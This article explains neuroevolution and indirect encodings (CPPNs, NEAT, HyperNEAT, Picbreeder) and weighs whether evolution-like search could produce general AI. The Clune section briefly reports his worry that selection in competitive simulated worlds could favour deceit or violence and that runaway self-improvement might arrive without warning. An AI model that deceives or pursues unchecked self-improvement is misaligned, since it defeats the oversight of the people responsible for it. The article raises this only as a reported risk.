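# Large-scale neuroevolution and indirect encodings as evidence that AI could be evolved

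## The claim that evolution could produce general AI

Neuroevolution is a way of finding neural networks by imitating natural selection. A program makes many variants of a network, scores each one on a task, keeps or combines the variants that score well, and repeats. For decades researchers used it mainly on small networks. Since 2017 they have applied it to networks with millions, and lately billions, of adjustable numbers. Some of them think the results support the idea that an evolution-like search on a big enough computer could produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as a human or smarter.

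The idea comes from biology, where natural selection led from the simplest replicators to the human brain without foresight. People disagree about whether a computer could repeat this with a practical amount of computation. Much of the disagreement is about how evolution compares with gradient descent, the method that nearly all of the AI industry uses instead.

### Training by gradients and training by selection

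A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives the output. Training means finding weights that give good outputs. The smallest example has one weight, w, and computes w times its input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 10 and w starts at 3. The output is 6, and the squared error, (6 − 10)², is 16.

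Gradient descent uses calculus to improve w. The derivative of the error with respect to w is −16 here, which means the error falls as w rises, so the method increases w. The size of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, w moves to 3.8 and the error drops to 5.76. A real network has one such derivative for every weight, and the full list is called the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers with the chain rule, the rule for differentiating a function inside a function. One backward pass yields the derivatives for all the weights and takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many weights there are.

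Developers train today's leading language models this way. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic tool as gradient descent on small random batches of text, with backpropagation computing the gradients. Developers commonly add Adam or AdamW, optimisers that adapt the step to each weight. The batches are small because computing an exact gradient for a single step would require a pass over the whole training text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Hostages* (2026) lists gradient descent and the chain rule among the basic mathematical components of models that prove theorems. Pretraining is the long first stage, which starts from random weights. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model for particular tasks.

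Reinforcement learning covers tasks where nobody can supply the right answer and the network receives only a reward. For example, a network that controls the paddle in a video game might give "up" a probability of 0.5. If the program randomly draws "up" and the network wins the point, a policy gradient method uses backpropagation to shift the weights so that "up" becomes a little more probable in that situation. After a lost point, it shifts them the other way. The method needs derivatives of the network but not of the game.

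Evolutionary search needs no derivatives. In the one-weight example, a genetic algorithm might add random changes, or mutations, to the parent weight of 3 to get a population of 2.6, 3.4 and 3.9. Their errors are 23.04, 10.24 and 4.84, so 3.9 has the best score, or fitness, and becomes the next parent. Evolution strategies (ES), in current machine learning usage, draw on every candidate. They move the weights towards an average of the random changes, with each change weighted by its score. When w is 3.5 and 2.5, the errors are 9 and 25, so the error falls by 16 as w rises by 1, which is the slope that calculus gave.

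Optimisers that use only scores are called zeroth-order methods. The example matches calculus exactly because there is one weight and the error is a parabola. With a billion weights, each random change alters all of them at once and returns one number, which carries very little information about any particular weight. This is the old objection to neuroevolution at scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes high dimensionality as the traditional limit on ES, and according to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), early implementations stayed at the scale of millions of weights.

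### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The best-known modern argument for producing general AI by search is Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019). Clune contrasted this with what he called the manual approach, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then assemble them. His partial list of blocks has dozens of entries, and he doubted that they would be easy to combine, since a block that works well with one block may fail with another. The notable successes up to then had combined about six to thirteen. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn the blocks and their arrangement automatically, starting from something much simpler.

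Clune gave two main reasons for taking this seriously. The first was that Darwinian evolution, which he called "a remarkably unintelligent algorithm", has already produced general intelligence, which shows that an algorithm of this type can work. The second was that learning has gradually replaced hand design in AI. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. Then they designed visual features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained the whole system from data, which worked better. Clune expected the same to happen to the design of learning systems themselves, and pointed to automatic searches that had already found better network designs than people had for some standard image benchmarks.

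The trend has been slower than the existence proof might suggest. Clune lists attention mechanisms and the Adam optimiser among the things an AI-generating algorithm could learn for itself, but in 2026 the developers of language models still rely on human-designed versions of both. This doesn't refute him, because he predicted that the manual path would produce better systems in the near to middle term, and he expressed "high uncertainty" about his view that the automatic path would reach general AI first.

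In Clune's scheme, such an algorithm needs three pillars. The first is learned architectures, where a search finds the network's layout. The second is learned learning algorithms, where an outer loop searches for a learner, which then learns each new task in an inner loop. In one version, the outer loop finds starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent learns quickly. In another, it trains a recurrent network (one that feeds its own activity back into itself) until that activity works as a learning procedure while the weights stay fixed.

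Clune thought the third pillar, generating environments, was the hardest and least studied. A learner needs tasks in a workable order, and people can't write enough of them by hand. Clune and colleagues had built a system called POET that invents obstacle courses for a simulated robot. It copies a course that some robot controller already handles, alters it slightly, and keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current controllers. A controller from one course can also replace the controller on another, which often helps a robot stuck with a poor way of moving. POET could vary only hills, gaps and stumps, so Clune also wanted "Darwin Complete" encodings, which could in principle express any learning environment.

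Clune's proposal does not require evolution as the search method. He wrote that AI-generating algorithms are not an "evolutionary approach", and complained that people kept calling them one. The outer loop can also use gradients, either by differentiating through the whole learning process or through policy gradients, and he mentioned Bayesian optimisation as another option. He also objected to the label because many machine learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss his idea by association. An outer loop that finds a good learning algorithm by gradient descent therefore supports Clune's programme without testing the power of evolutionary search, while tuning a language model with an evolution strategy tests evolutionary search but may have no bearing on any of the pillars.

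Clune also thought this route more dangerous than the manual one, because it is meant to start a runaway process, the decisive step might come without much warning, and selection in a harshly competitive simulated world could favour deceit or violence. In a later statement, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argued that someone will build self-improving AI anyway and that the benefits are more likely to outweigh the risks. The programme is now well funded. Recursive, a company whose founders' earlier work includes AI-generating algorithms, according to Amazon, came out of stealth in May 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion. In its launch announcement, as reported in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company called AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms the fastest path to superintelligence.

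### How much the existence proof proves

Evolution produced human intelligence, but that doesn't show that evolving intelligence is not too hard. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two possible universes. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it develops on only one in 10^1000 of them. In either universe, every civilisation that looks into its own origins will find that evolution succeeded on its planet. We therefore can't tell which universe we are in from the fact of human evolution alone, and in the unlucky one, a programmer who copied evolution faithfully would have to simulate an infeasible number of planets.

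How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers of your kind. If that set is evolved intelligent beings, all of them see that intelligence evolved, so the observation doesn't favour either universe. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes the easy universe 10^1000 times likelier than before, and almost no evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom conceded that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation may seem objectionable.

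Anyone who shares that unease has to look for events that did not need to happen for us to be here. The evolution of octopus intelligence is one. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently, as did crows and elephants. So the evolution of fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was probably not a fluke. But all these lineages inherited nervous systems that had evolved only once, and no surviving lineage other than ours has reached human-level intelligence.

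The timing of evolution on Earth gives further evidence about its difficulty. A step in evolution is hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there had been many hard steps, most planets that completed them would have done so near the end of their habitable period, whereas Earth may have had about a billion years left. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that, with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Earth's timing therefore makes hundreds of hard steps very unlikely. It doesn't limit how hard any one step was, because on planets where a step succeeded, it would typically have taken about as long whether it was expected to take twenty billion years or a trillion.

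Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection is wholly or moderately defused, depending on which assumption one adopts. The evidence also seems strongest where an engineer most needs it, since a programmer who starts with artificial neurons doesn't need whatever luck was involved in the evolution of natural ones.

The amount of computation required is the harder problem. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, and called the result the evolution anchor. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that their nervous systems performed, on average, about as much computation as a nematode's, which she put at 10^4 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A nematode is a tiny worm. That makes 10^25 FLOP a second, or 10^41 FLOP over roughly 10^16 seconds. Epoch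 AI compared this in 2022 with the training of Google's language model PaLM, which had taken about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 17 orders of magnitude less.

Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons and estimated that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. Over that year, it would perform between about 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations, so Cotra's total falls towards the low end. Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate bodies or their environment.

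Both works suggest that an engineer should be able to use less computation than such numbers imply. Natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, survival is a noisy test of intelligence, and much of selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Cotra gave only a 10% probability to the hypothesis that evolution's computation is the right guide to what transformative AI would need, and another 10% to the possibility that it would need more. She also noted that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, had used less computation than her estimate for one second of evolutionary history. The size of the possible savings is unknown, and Shulman and Bostrom wrote that they might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The existence proof therefore shows that evolving general intelligence is possible, but experiments are needed to find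 out how much computation it would take.

### Three claims to keep apart

Enthusiasts and critics of neuroevolution often argue about three claims as if they were one.

One claim is that evolutionary search can optimise very large networks, setting millions or billions of weights using only scores, without derivatives. The 2017 experiments at OpenAI and Uber, on game-playing networks of up to about four million weights, are relevant to this claim, as is recent work on language models. Success would show that selection can set weights, which gradient methods already do, but not that it can design a mind.

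A short genome can specify a large, useful network. Cotra puts the human genome at about 750 million bytes and the brain at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or more than a hundred thousand synapses per byte. The genome is too small to list every connection, so it must work more like a recipe. In neuroevolution, a direct encoding lists every weight, while an indirect encoding is a shorter description from which a program generates the weights. A good indirect encoding would let evolution search a far smaller space. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon find one as compact as the genome. Each parameter would have to account for millions of operations per second, compared with somewhere between 1 and 100 per pass in ordinary networks, and she reasoned that if this were easy, people would already be doing it to save money.

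A search over learning algorithms, Clune's second pillar, can find good ones. This comes closest to what natural evolution did, since a newborn brain is mostly a capacity to learn. The search takes a lot of compute because it has to run each candidate through training before scoring it.

Evidence can support one of these claims without supporting the others. If a team improved a pretrained language model with random changes to its weights, the result would support the claim about scale. It would provide almost no evidence about short genomes or the discovery of learning algorithms, because people designed the architecture and pretrained the model with gradient descent.

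### Measures of cost

Whether evolution did well in a given experiment depends on whether one measures samples, total computation or elapsed time. Samples are the trials or examples that a method uses, such as games played or answers graded. Total computation is the number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP, or more loosely the hours of processor time. Elapsed time, also called wall-clock time, is how long the experiment takes from start to finish.

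If a generation has 1,000 candidates and each takes a minute to test, the generation takes almost 17 hours on one processor but only a minute on 1,000 processors, with the same samples and total computation. Evolutionary methods split up well in this way because each candidate can be tested independently, so a very short reported training time may still involve a very large amount of computing. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts from the problem that standard ES often needs a great many processor-hours, which means long waits for anyone with few processors.

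Memory use, however, can favor evolution strategies (ES) over backpropagation. Backpropagation must store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, while ES runs only forward passes. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that ES saves memory and is easy to run in parallel, but describes its practical viability as unclear.

All three measures usually start from zero when the experiment begins. This is reasonable for a network with random weights, but for a pretrained language model it leaves out the largest part of the total, the gradient-based training on trillions of tokens that took place before the first mutation.

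## Compositional pattern-producing networks and the images they evolved

The human genome can be much shorter than a list of the brain's connections partly because bodies are full of regularities. The left hand mirrors the right, and the fingers are variations on one design, so the same genes can serve for many parts. Researchers who wanted a similarly compact encoding for computers at first imitated how organisms grow. Some simulated the chemistry of cells, and others wrote grammars that expand a few symbols into a large structure. In *Compositional pattern producing networks* (2007), the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley proposed an encoding that does not simulate growth.

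In an embryo, the concentration of certain chemicals varies from one end to the other, and a cell's position in these gradients helps determine what it becomes. A computer doesn't need to simulate the chemicals, because it already has the coordinates of every point. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes the coordinates of a point as input and outputs what belongs there, such as the brightness of a pixel. It computes each point separately, without simulating growth or interactions between neighbours.

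### Drawing with a sine and a Gaussian

Most neural networks apply the same simple function at every hidden node. In a CPPN, one node may compute a sine and another a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve. A Gaussian has the same value at x and −x, so any pattern that depends only on its output is symmetric. A sine repeats at regular intervals, so it produces repeating patterns.

Consider a CPPN with one node of each kind, drawing a picture whose horizontal coordinate x runs from −1 to 1. The first node computes sin(2πx + π/2). The second computes 2e^(−x²) − 1, a Gaussian rescaled so that its peak is 1. The output is half the sum of the two, where −1 means black and 1 means white. Five pixels in a row then get these values:

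| x | Sine node | Gaussian node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −0.26 | 0.37 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.26 | 0.37 |

Alone, the sine node would draw three equally white stripes, and the Gaussian node would draw one light band that darkens towards the edges. Together they draw three stripes with the brightest in the middle. This is repetition with variation, as in the fingers of a hand. The network does not use the vertical coordinate, so every row is the same and the stripes run from top to bottom.

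This network has five weights: two into the sine node, one into the Gaussian node and two into the output. They determine the whole picture at any resolution, including all 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 version. A mutation that doubled the weight 2π would make the stripes twice as dense everywhere. With a direct encoding that listed every pixel, the same change would take thousands of coordinated mutations. The network can be this small because the picture is regular. Random noise has no short description, so a CPPN that drew a particular pattern of noise would need about as much information as the list of pixels.

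Stanley tested the idea by letting people select among evolving images. The images had structural motifs that researchers usually credited to simulated development, and *Compositional pattern producing networks* concludes that local interaction may not be essential to what makes natural encoding useful. A later method, HyperNEAT, uses the same kind of network to generate the connection weights of a larger network, taking as inputs the coordinates of the two nodes that each connection joins.

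### How NEAT evolves a network's wiring

A search for CPPNs has to find the wiring as well as the weights. Stanley already had an algorithm for this, NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT). *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) had introduced it for control problems. A NEAT genome is a list of nodes and a list of weighted connections. The first generation of networks is very small. Mutations then change a weight, add a connection between two nodes, or split a connection by inserting a new node. When NEAT evolves CPPNs, it also picks a function for each node.

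Combining two parents is difficult when their wiring differs. Suppose two networks each have hidden nodes A, B and C that do the same jobs, but one genome lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. A child that takes part of its genome from each can end up with C, B, C, with two copies of C and no A. With n hidden nodes there are n! equivalent orders. NEAT deals with this by giving each new gene a number, called a historical marking, which all the gene's descendants keep. Genes with the same number have the same origin, so the program can line up two genomes of different lengths before it mixes them.

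New structure also needs time, because a newly added node usually makes a network worse until evolution has tuned its weights. Ordinary selection would remove the node before then, so NEAT uses the historical markings to sort similar genomes into species. Networks within a species share their fitness, which keeps any one species from taking over, and a network with an unusual new part competes mainly against others like it. On a standard benchmark, balancing poles on a moving cart, Stanley and Miikkulainen found that NEAT was 5 times faster than the best method with fixed wiring and 25 times faster than an earlier indirect encoding.

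Stanley and Miikkulainen chose a direct encoding for NEAT in 2002 because indirect encodings could bias the search in unpredictable ways. CPPNs combine the two approaches, since the genome lists every part of the CPPN directly and the CPPN indirectly encodes the picture.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website, open from 2008 to about 2016, where the public bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, each drawn by its own CPPN, and clicked on one or more. The site mutated the chosen networks, crossed them if there were several, and showed the next 15. Users could publish an image they liked, and anyone could continue breeding from it. The site had no fitness function and no target. Picbreeder also dropped speciation because people with different tastes already kept the population varied, as Kumar, Clune and colleagues explain in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025).

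Most possible CPPNs draw uninterpretable blobs, but users found ones that drew skulls, butterflies, cars, apples and faces. The networks were very small. The best-known image, a skull, came from a CPPN with 23 functions and 57 connections that evolved over 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users picked them because they found those images appealing in themselves.

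At 15 images a generation, the skull's lineage required about 1,110 candidates. This understates the search, because people singled out the skull afterwards from everything the site had produced. The surviving data cover 9,758 published images, according to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), and the average session lasted a little over 20 generations, which suggests roughly three million candidates in total. The search used very little computation by modern standards, but a person had to look at every generation.

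### Aiming at images that evolution had already found

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether NEAT could evolve Picbreeder images when they were set as targets. They used the site's own CPPN and mutation code, but replaced the human with a fitness function that compared each candidate with the target image by pixel brightness and by the differences between neighbouring pixels. They raised the population from 15 to 150, restored speciation, and gave each target 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if its fitness passed 0.75 out of 1.

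| Target | Original generations | Original functions / connections | Successful runs | Average functions / connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 / 5 | 14 of 20 | 19.5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 / 7 | 11 of 20 | 20.3 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10 / 16 | 1 of 20 | 18 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 / 12 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 / 75 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 / 57 | 0 of 20 | – |

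Each failed run tested 4.5 million candidates, more than the rough total for the Picbreeder site. The fitness function could guide a search once the wiring was right, since 19 of 20 runs given the correct wiring for the simplest target found suitable values for its five weights.

Woolley and Stanley blamed the objective itself. In the eye's original lineage, the images from roughly the first seven generations look nothing like an eye. A fitness function that measures resemblance would discard them, and a more accurate one would discard them more reliably. The run that did re-evolve the eye passed through images that looked like eyes and took 4,840 generations. They argued that selection for resemblance also favours piecemeal fixes, each adding structure to patch one part of the picture, so even successful runs end with bloated networks.

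The evidence for bloat is weaker than the evidence for failure. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate, the final networks had roughly 20 functions and 25 connections whatever the target. The original skull and butterfly networks had far more connections. Thousands of generations of structural mutation with no penalty for size might produce networks of about this size under any selection rule, and the experiment did not control for that.

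The comparison is also uneven, because Picbreeder's users could stop at any picture they liked, whereas each run had to reach a particular one. Woolley and Stanley acknowledged that a person who set out to breed the skull from scratch would find it virtually impossible too. They argued that people should judge an evolutionary algorithm by whether it keeps producing interesting things, since nature never aimed at flight or human intelligence. If they are right, the existence proof from biology supports searches without a fixed goal more than it supports the usual practice of evolving a network towards a high score. One automated alternative is novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

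When there is a target, gradient descent is far better at this task than evolution. Summarising later work on Picbreeder targets, Earle and colleagues report that evolution towards a single objective fails, adding a search for diversity helps, and gradient descent on a network with predefined wiring works well.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues, including Stanley, Jeff Clune and the evolutionary computation researcher Joel Lehman, used gradient descent to train networks to copy three Picbreeder images: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. They then compared how the evolved and trained networks produced each image.

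Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the skull's original, irregular wiring. The team therefore converted each evolved CPPN into an equivalent network with regular layers, adding nodes that pass a value along unchanged wherever a connection had skipped a layer. They then randomised the weights of each layered network and trained it for 100,000 steps, with every step covering all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image. The trained copies looked the same as the originals. The layered network could also hold the evolved weights, so the space that gradient descent searched included an exact copy of the evolved solution.

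A CPPN's only inputs are coordinates, so the output of any hidden node can be drawn as an image that shows exactly what the node contributes. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy has no symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output. Its hidden nodes show irregular patches and fine ripples that combine into a skull only at the end.

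Kumar and colleagues called the trained version a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms draw the two sides of the skull, although one would do, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

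Further evidence came from weight sweeps, in which the researchers varied one weight, kept the rest fixed and redrew the image. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. The paper shows sweeps chosen to present each method at its best, but the team released the full set.

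The team also checked whether the trained network had organised features that were spread across several nodes and so could not be seen in any single node or weight. Re-expressing the activations along their main directions of variation made the trained skull network look only slightly more organised. The team also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how the features are divided up. This still produced meaningful variations in the evolved network's image and distortions in the trained network's. Networks with ReLU, a standard activation function, were disorganised as well.

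Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, before anything like a skull did, and later features built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favoured finding symmetry first.

They suggest that large language models may have the same defect. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They point out that the underlying fracture could survive such an improvement, since the network trained to reproduce the skull also draws it flawlessly despite its fractured internals. But then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside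 the models.

### Objections and tests from 2026

Three images are a small sample, and Kumar and colleagues judged the networks mostly by eye. The task may also encourage fracture. A network trained on every pixel of one picture can reach a low error by fitting each side separately, so it gains little from learning the symmetry, whereas a network trained on millions of different skulls might gain a lot. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open.

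It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond tiny coordinate networks. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can represent independent parts of a situation in perpendicular directions of their internal activity. This would be evidence against entanglement in those cases, but a network could still have redundant mechanisms for the same concept.

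The architecture explains part of the difference between the evolved and trained networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its remaining weights and retrained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, the hidden nodes became partly organised and often symmetric. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed nodes that duplicated others. They then changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. A weight passed if it did. In their best pruned networks, 18% of the weights passed for the skull, 28% for the butterfly and 24% for the apple, while networks pruned by standard methods scored zero. The scores peaked at a particular network depth for each image. The test is crude, since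 a weight with no effect on the picture would also pass, but the results indicate that gradient descent can find some of this structure with suitable wiring.

The human selectors are a more serious complication for crediting evolution. Picbreeder's users saw a network's mutated offspring, so a network whose mutants were mostly ruined gave them little to choose from. Their choices therefore favoured networks that vary in meaningful ways, the property that the weight sweeps later revealed, whereas conventional training rewards only the finished output.

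Earle and colleagues tried to automate the users' role in Picbreeder by rebuilding it with vision-language models in their place. Ten agents worked in parallel on a shared archive, and each session lasted 20 generations. The models produced recognisable images, but the researchers found the human archive more evocative and diverse, with bigger leaps between published images. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. When the team made every action random, their measure of how well the archive covered 1,824 kinds of object fell only from 0.087 to 0.082, so either the measure misses what matters or the models' choices added little.

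Lehman and Stanley tested whether the internal difference has practical consequences in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They used gradient descent to retrain networks that drew the same image on only one region of it, for example to open the skull's mouth. They then trained the networks back to the original and repeated the cycle 30 times. They measured how much each network had forgotten by its error on the rest of the image, which the retraining never covered. Picbreeder networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones, even after the researchers had searched for the best settings for the conventional networks.

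The advantage disappeared when the change did not suit the network's structure. Every network forgot badly when the new target was the skull with an X painted on one side. Most of the other targets were made by sweeping weights in the Picbreeder networks, which could have favoured those networks, so Lehman and Stanley also had an image-editing model draw a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The advantage held for both, although they report that not all such targets worked equally well. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, which supports the view that their compact organisation was protecting them. The experiments used the same three images as before, and Lehman and Stanley had helped to propose the original hypothesis.

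Another team that includes Lehman and Stanley has weakened the case that such representations require evolution. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network by gradient descent to draw the butterfly, while a second network was trained to compress the activity of the first network's hidden nodes into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Training penalized the first network for activity that the second could not reconstruct. The first network's hidden nodes became visibly more regular, although its output nearly matched that of a network trained without the penalty.

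Sheppard and colleagues then applied the method to a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a task where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, the median number of training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on new problems was about a twelfth of the number needed with weight decay, a standard technique, alone. Total computation fell by less because the second network also needs training. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that well-organised representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder. The newer results suggest that gradient descent with a suitable penalty may also produce them, with the evolved networks used only as a guide to what to reward.

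## HyperNEAT, a small network that generates a large one

A CPPN that draws a picture takes the coordinates of one point as input. If it takes the coordinates of two points instead, its output can describe the relation between them, such as how strongly one neuron should influence another. Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) used this idea in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* to let evolution search among regular patterns of connections rather than individual weights. Their method is HyperNEAT, short for Hypercube-based NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies. The hypercube is the four-dimensional space of the CPPN's inputs, with two coordinates for each of the two neurons.

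### From four coordinates to a weight

The experimenter first positions the neurons of the large network in a layout called the substrate. In a simple case, the inputs form an 11 × 11 grid and the outputs form another, with coordinates running from −1 to 1 on each. For every pair of an input neuron at (x1, y1) and an output neuron at (x2, y2), the program feeds the four coordinates to the CPPN, which outputs one number. If the number is close to zero, the program leaves the connection out. Otherwise it rescales the number into a weight.

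Suppose the CPPN has two Gaussian nodes, one receiving 3(x1 − x2) and the other 3(y1 − y2), and its output is the sum of the two Gaussians minus 1. Suppose also that an output between −0.2 and 0.2 means no connection, and that the program stretches the remaining values so that the strongest weights are 3 and −3. Neighbouring neurons are 0.2 apart, which gives these weights:

| Output neuron's position relative to the input neuron | CPPN output | Weight |
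|---|---|---|
| Same place | 1 | 3 |
| One step along a row or column | 0.70 | 1.87 |
| One step diagonally | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Two steps along a row or column | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Five steps along a row or column | 0.00 | no connection |
| Five steps diagonally | −1.00 | −3.00 |

Inputs close to an output neuron's position excite it, and inputs far away in both directions suppress it. All 121 output neurons have the same pattern because this CPPN uses only the differences between coordinates. If it also used x1 itself, the pattern could vary gradually across the grid.

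Once the program has all the weights, it runs the large network on the task, and the network's score becomes the fitness of the CPPN. NEAT then mutates, crosses and selects the CPPNs as it would if they generated pictures. One mutation in the CPPN can change thousands of the large network's weights in a coordinated way, though NEAT never mutates the large network directly.

Two 11 × 11 layers have 121 × 121 = 14,641 possible connections between them. Two 55 × 55 layers have 3,025 × 3,025 = 9,150,625, so a direct encoding would need 625 times as many numbers for the larger network. The example CPPN needs seven numbers for either network: four weights into the Gaussian nodes, two into the output, and the constant −1. The coordinates still run from −1 to 1, so the finer grid samples the same pattern at more closely spaced points.

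HyperNEAT reduces the size of the search space but not the computation for each candidate. To build one 55 × 55 network, the program must query the CPPN more than nine million times, and every pass through the finished network uses all the resulting weights.

### Finding the larger square

Stanley and colleagues tested the rescaling on a visual task. Two black squares, one three times as wide as the other, appear on a grid of on-off sensors, and the most active output neuron must be at the centre of the larger square. The correct rule is the same wherever the squares are, so the task suits an encoding that repeats a pattern. The team evolved CPPNs on an 11 × 11 grid and then used them to generate networks at higher resolutions without further evolution. They report successful networks with over eight million connections.

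That is about twice as many weights as in the largest game-playing networks that Uber evolved in 2017, but a rule that fits on one line can solve the task. The hand-built CPPN in the example above does so on the 11 × 11 grid. A small square covers one sensor and contributes 3 to the output neuron at its position. A large square covers nine sensors and contributes 3 + 4 × 1.87 + 4 × 0.73, or about 13.4, to the neuron at its centre. The small square can reduce that by at most 3, so the right neuron still has the highest activity. Evolution had to find such a rule from scores alone.

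Rescaling can also work for memory. *HyperENTM* (2017) applied HyperNEAT to a neural Turing machine, a network that reads from and writes to a separate memory. The task was to copy rows of bits. Some networks that were evolved on 9-bit rows could copy 1,000-bit rows without further training. As with the squares, the larger problem needed the same connection pattern repeated more often. Querying the old CPPN at more points would not solve a larger problem that required new kinds of structure.

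### Problems with exceptions

Most real problems are less uniform. *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) compared HyperNEAT with direct encodings on three problems that could be made gradually less regular. It mainly compared HyperNEAT with fixed-topology NEAT (FT-NEAT), which evolves every weight of the same large network separately. On the robot problem, it also used ordinary NEAT, which can add hidden neurons.

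| Problem | Connections in the large network | Candidates per run | How the team reduced regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a list of target weights | 81 | 1,000,000 | Made more of the targets random |
| Copy each input to an assigned output | 2,401 | 1,000,000 | Scattered the assigned outputs |
| Make a four-legged robot walk | 800 | 150,000 | Gave more joints a fixed error |

In the first problem, a chosen share of the 81 target weights had one common value and the rest were random. After 100 generations, HyperNEAT was ahead of FT-NEAT wherever at least 60% of the targets were the same. After 1,000 generations, HyperNEAT was ahead only when all 81 targets were the same. The two methods tied when 90% were the same, and FT-NEAT was ahead on all the less regular versions.

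HyperNEAT's loss on random targets is unsurprising, since they have no short description. Its result on the 90% version is more worrying. About 73 of the weights in that target share a value and eight do not. HyperNEAT quickly produced weights close to the common value, but hundreds of further generations did not produce the exceptions.

HyperNEAT did better on the second problem, where each of 49 inputs must connect to one assigned output and no other. The correct network has 49 positive weights and 2,352 zeros. When every assigned output was in the same row and column as its input, HyperNEAT solved the problem perfectly in eight of ten runs. It beat FT-NEAT even when the team assigned the outputs at random. Clune and colleagues attribute this to a remaining regularity, which is that every input still needs one connection on and all the others off.

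The robot had 12 joints, and its fitness depended on how far it moved in six simulated seconds. Earlier researchers had often failed to evolve all four legs at once, so they evolved a controller for one leg and copied it to the others by hand. HyperNEAT could find this repetition on its own. The team made the problem less regular by giving some joints a constant error of up to 2.5 degrees, like a manufacturing fault. As on the other problems, the more regular the problem was, the better HyperNEAT did relative to the direct encodings. The team still supplied some of the structure by giving each leg its own row in the grid of neurons and including a sine wave as an input, which made rhythmic movement easier.

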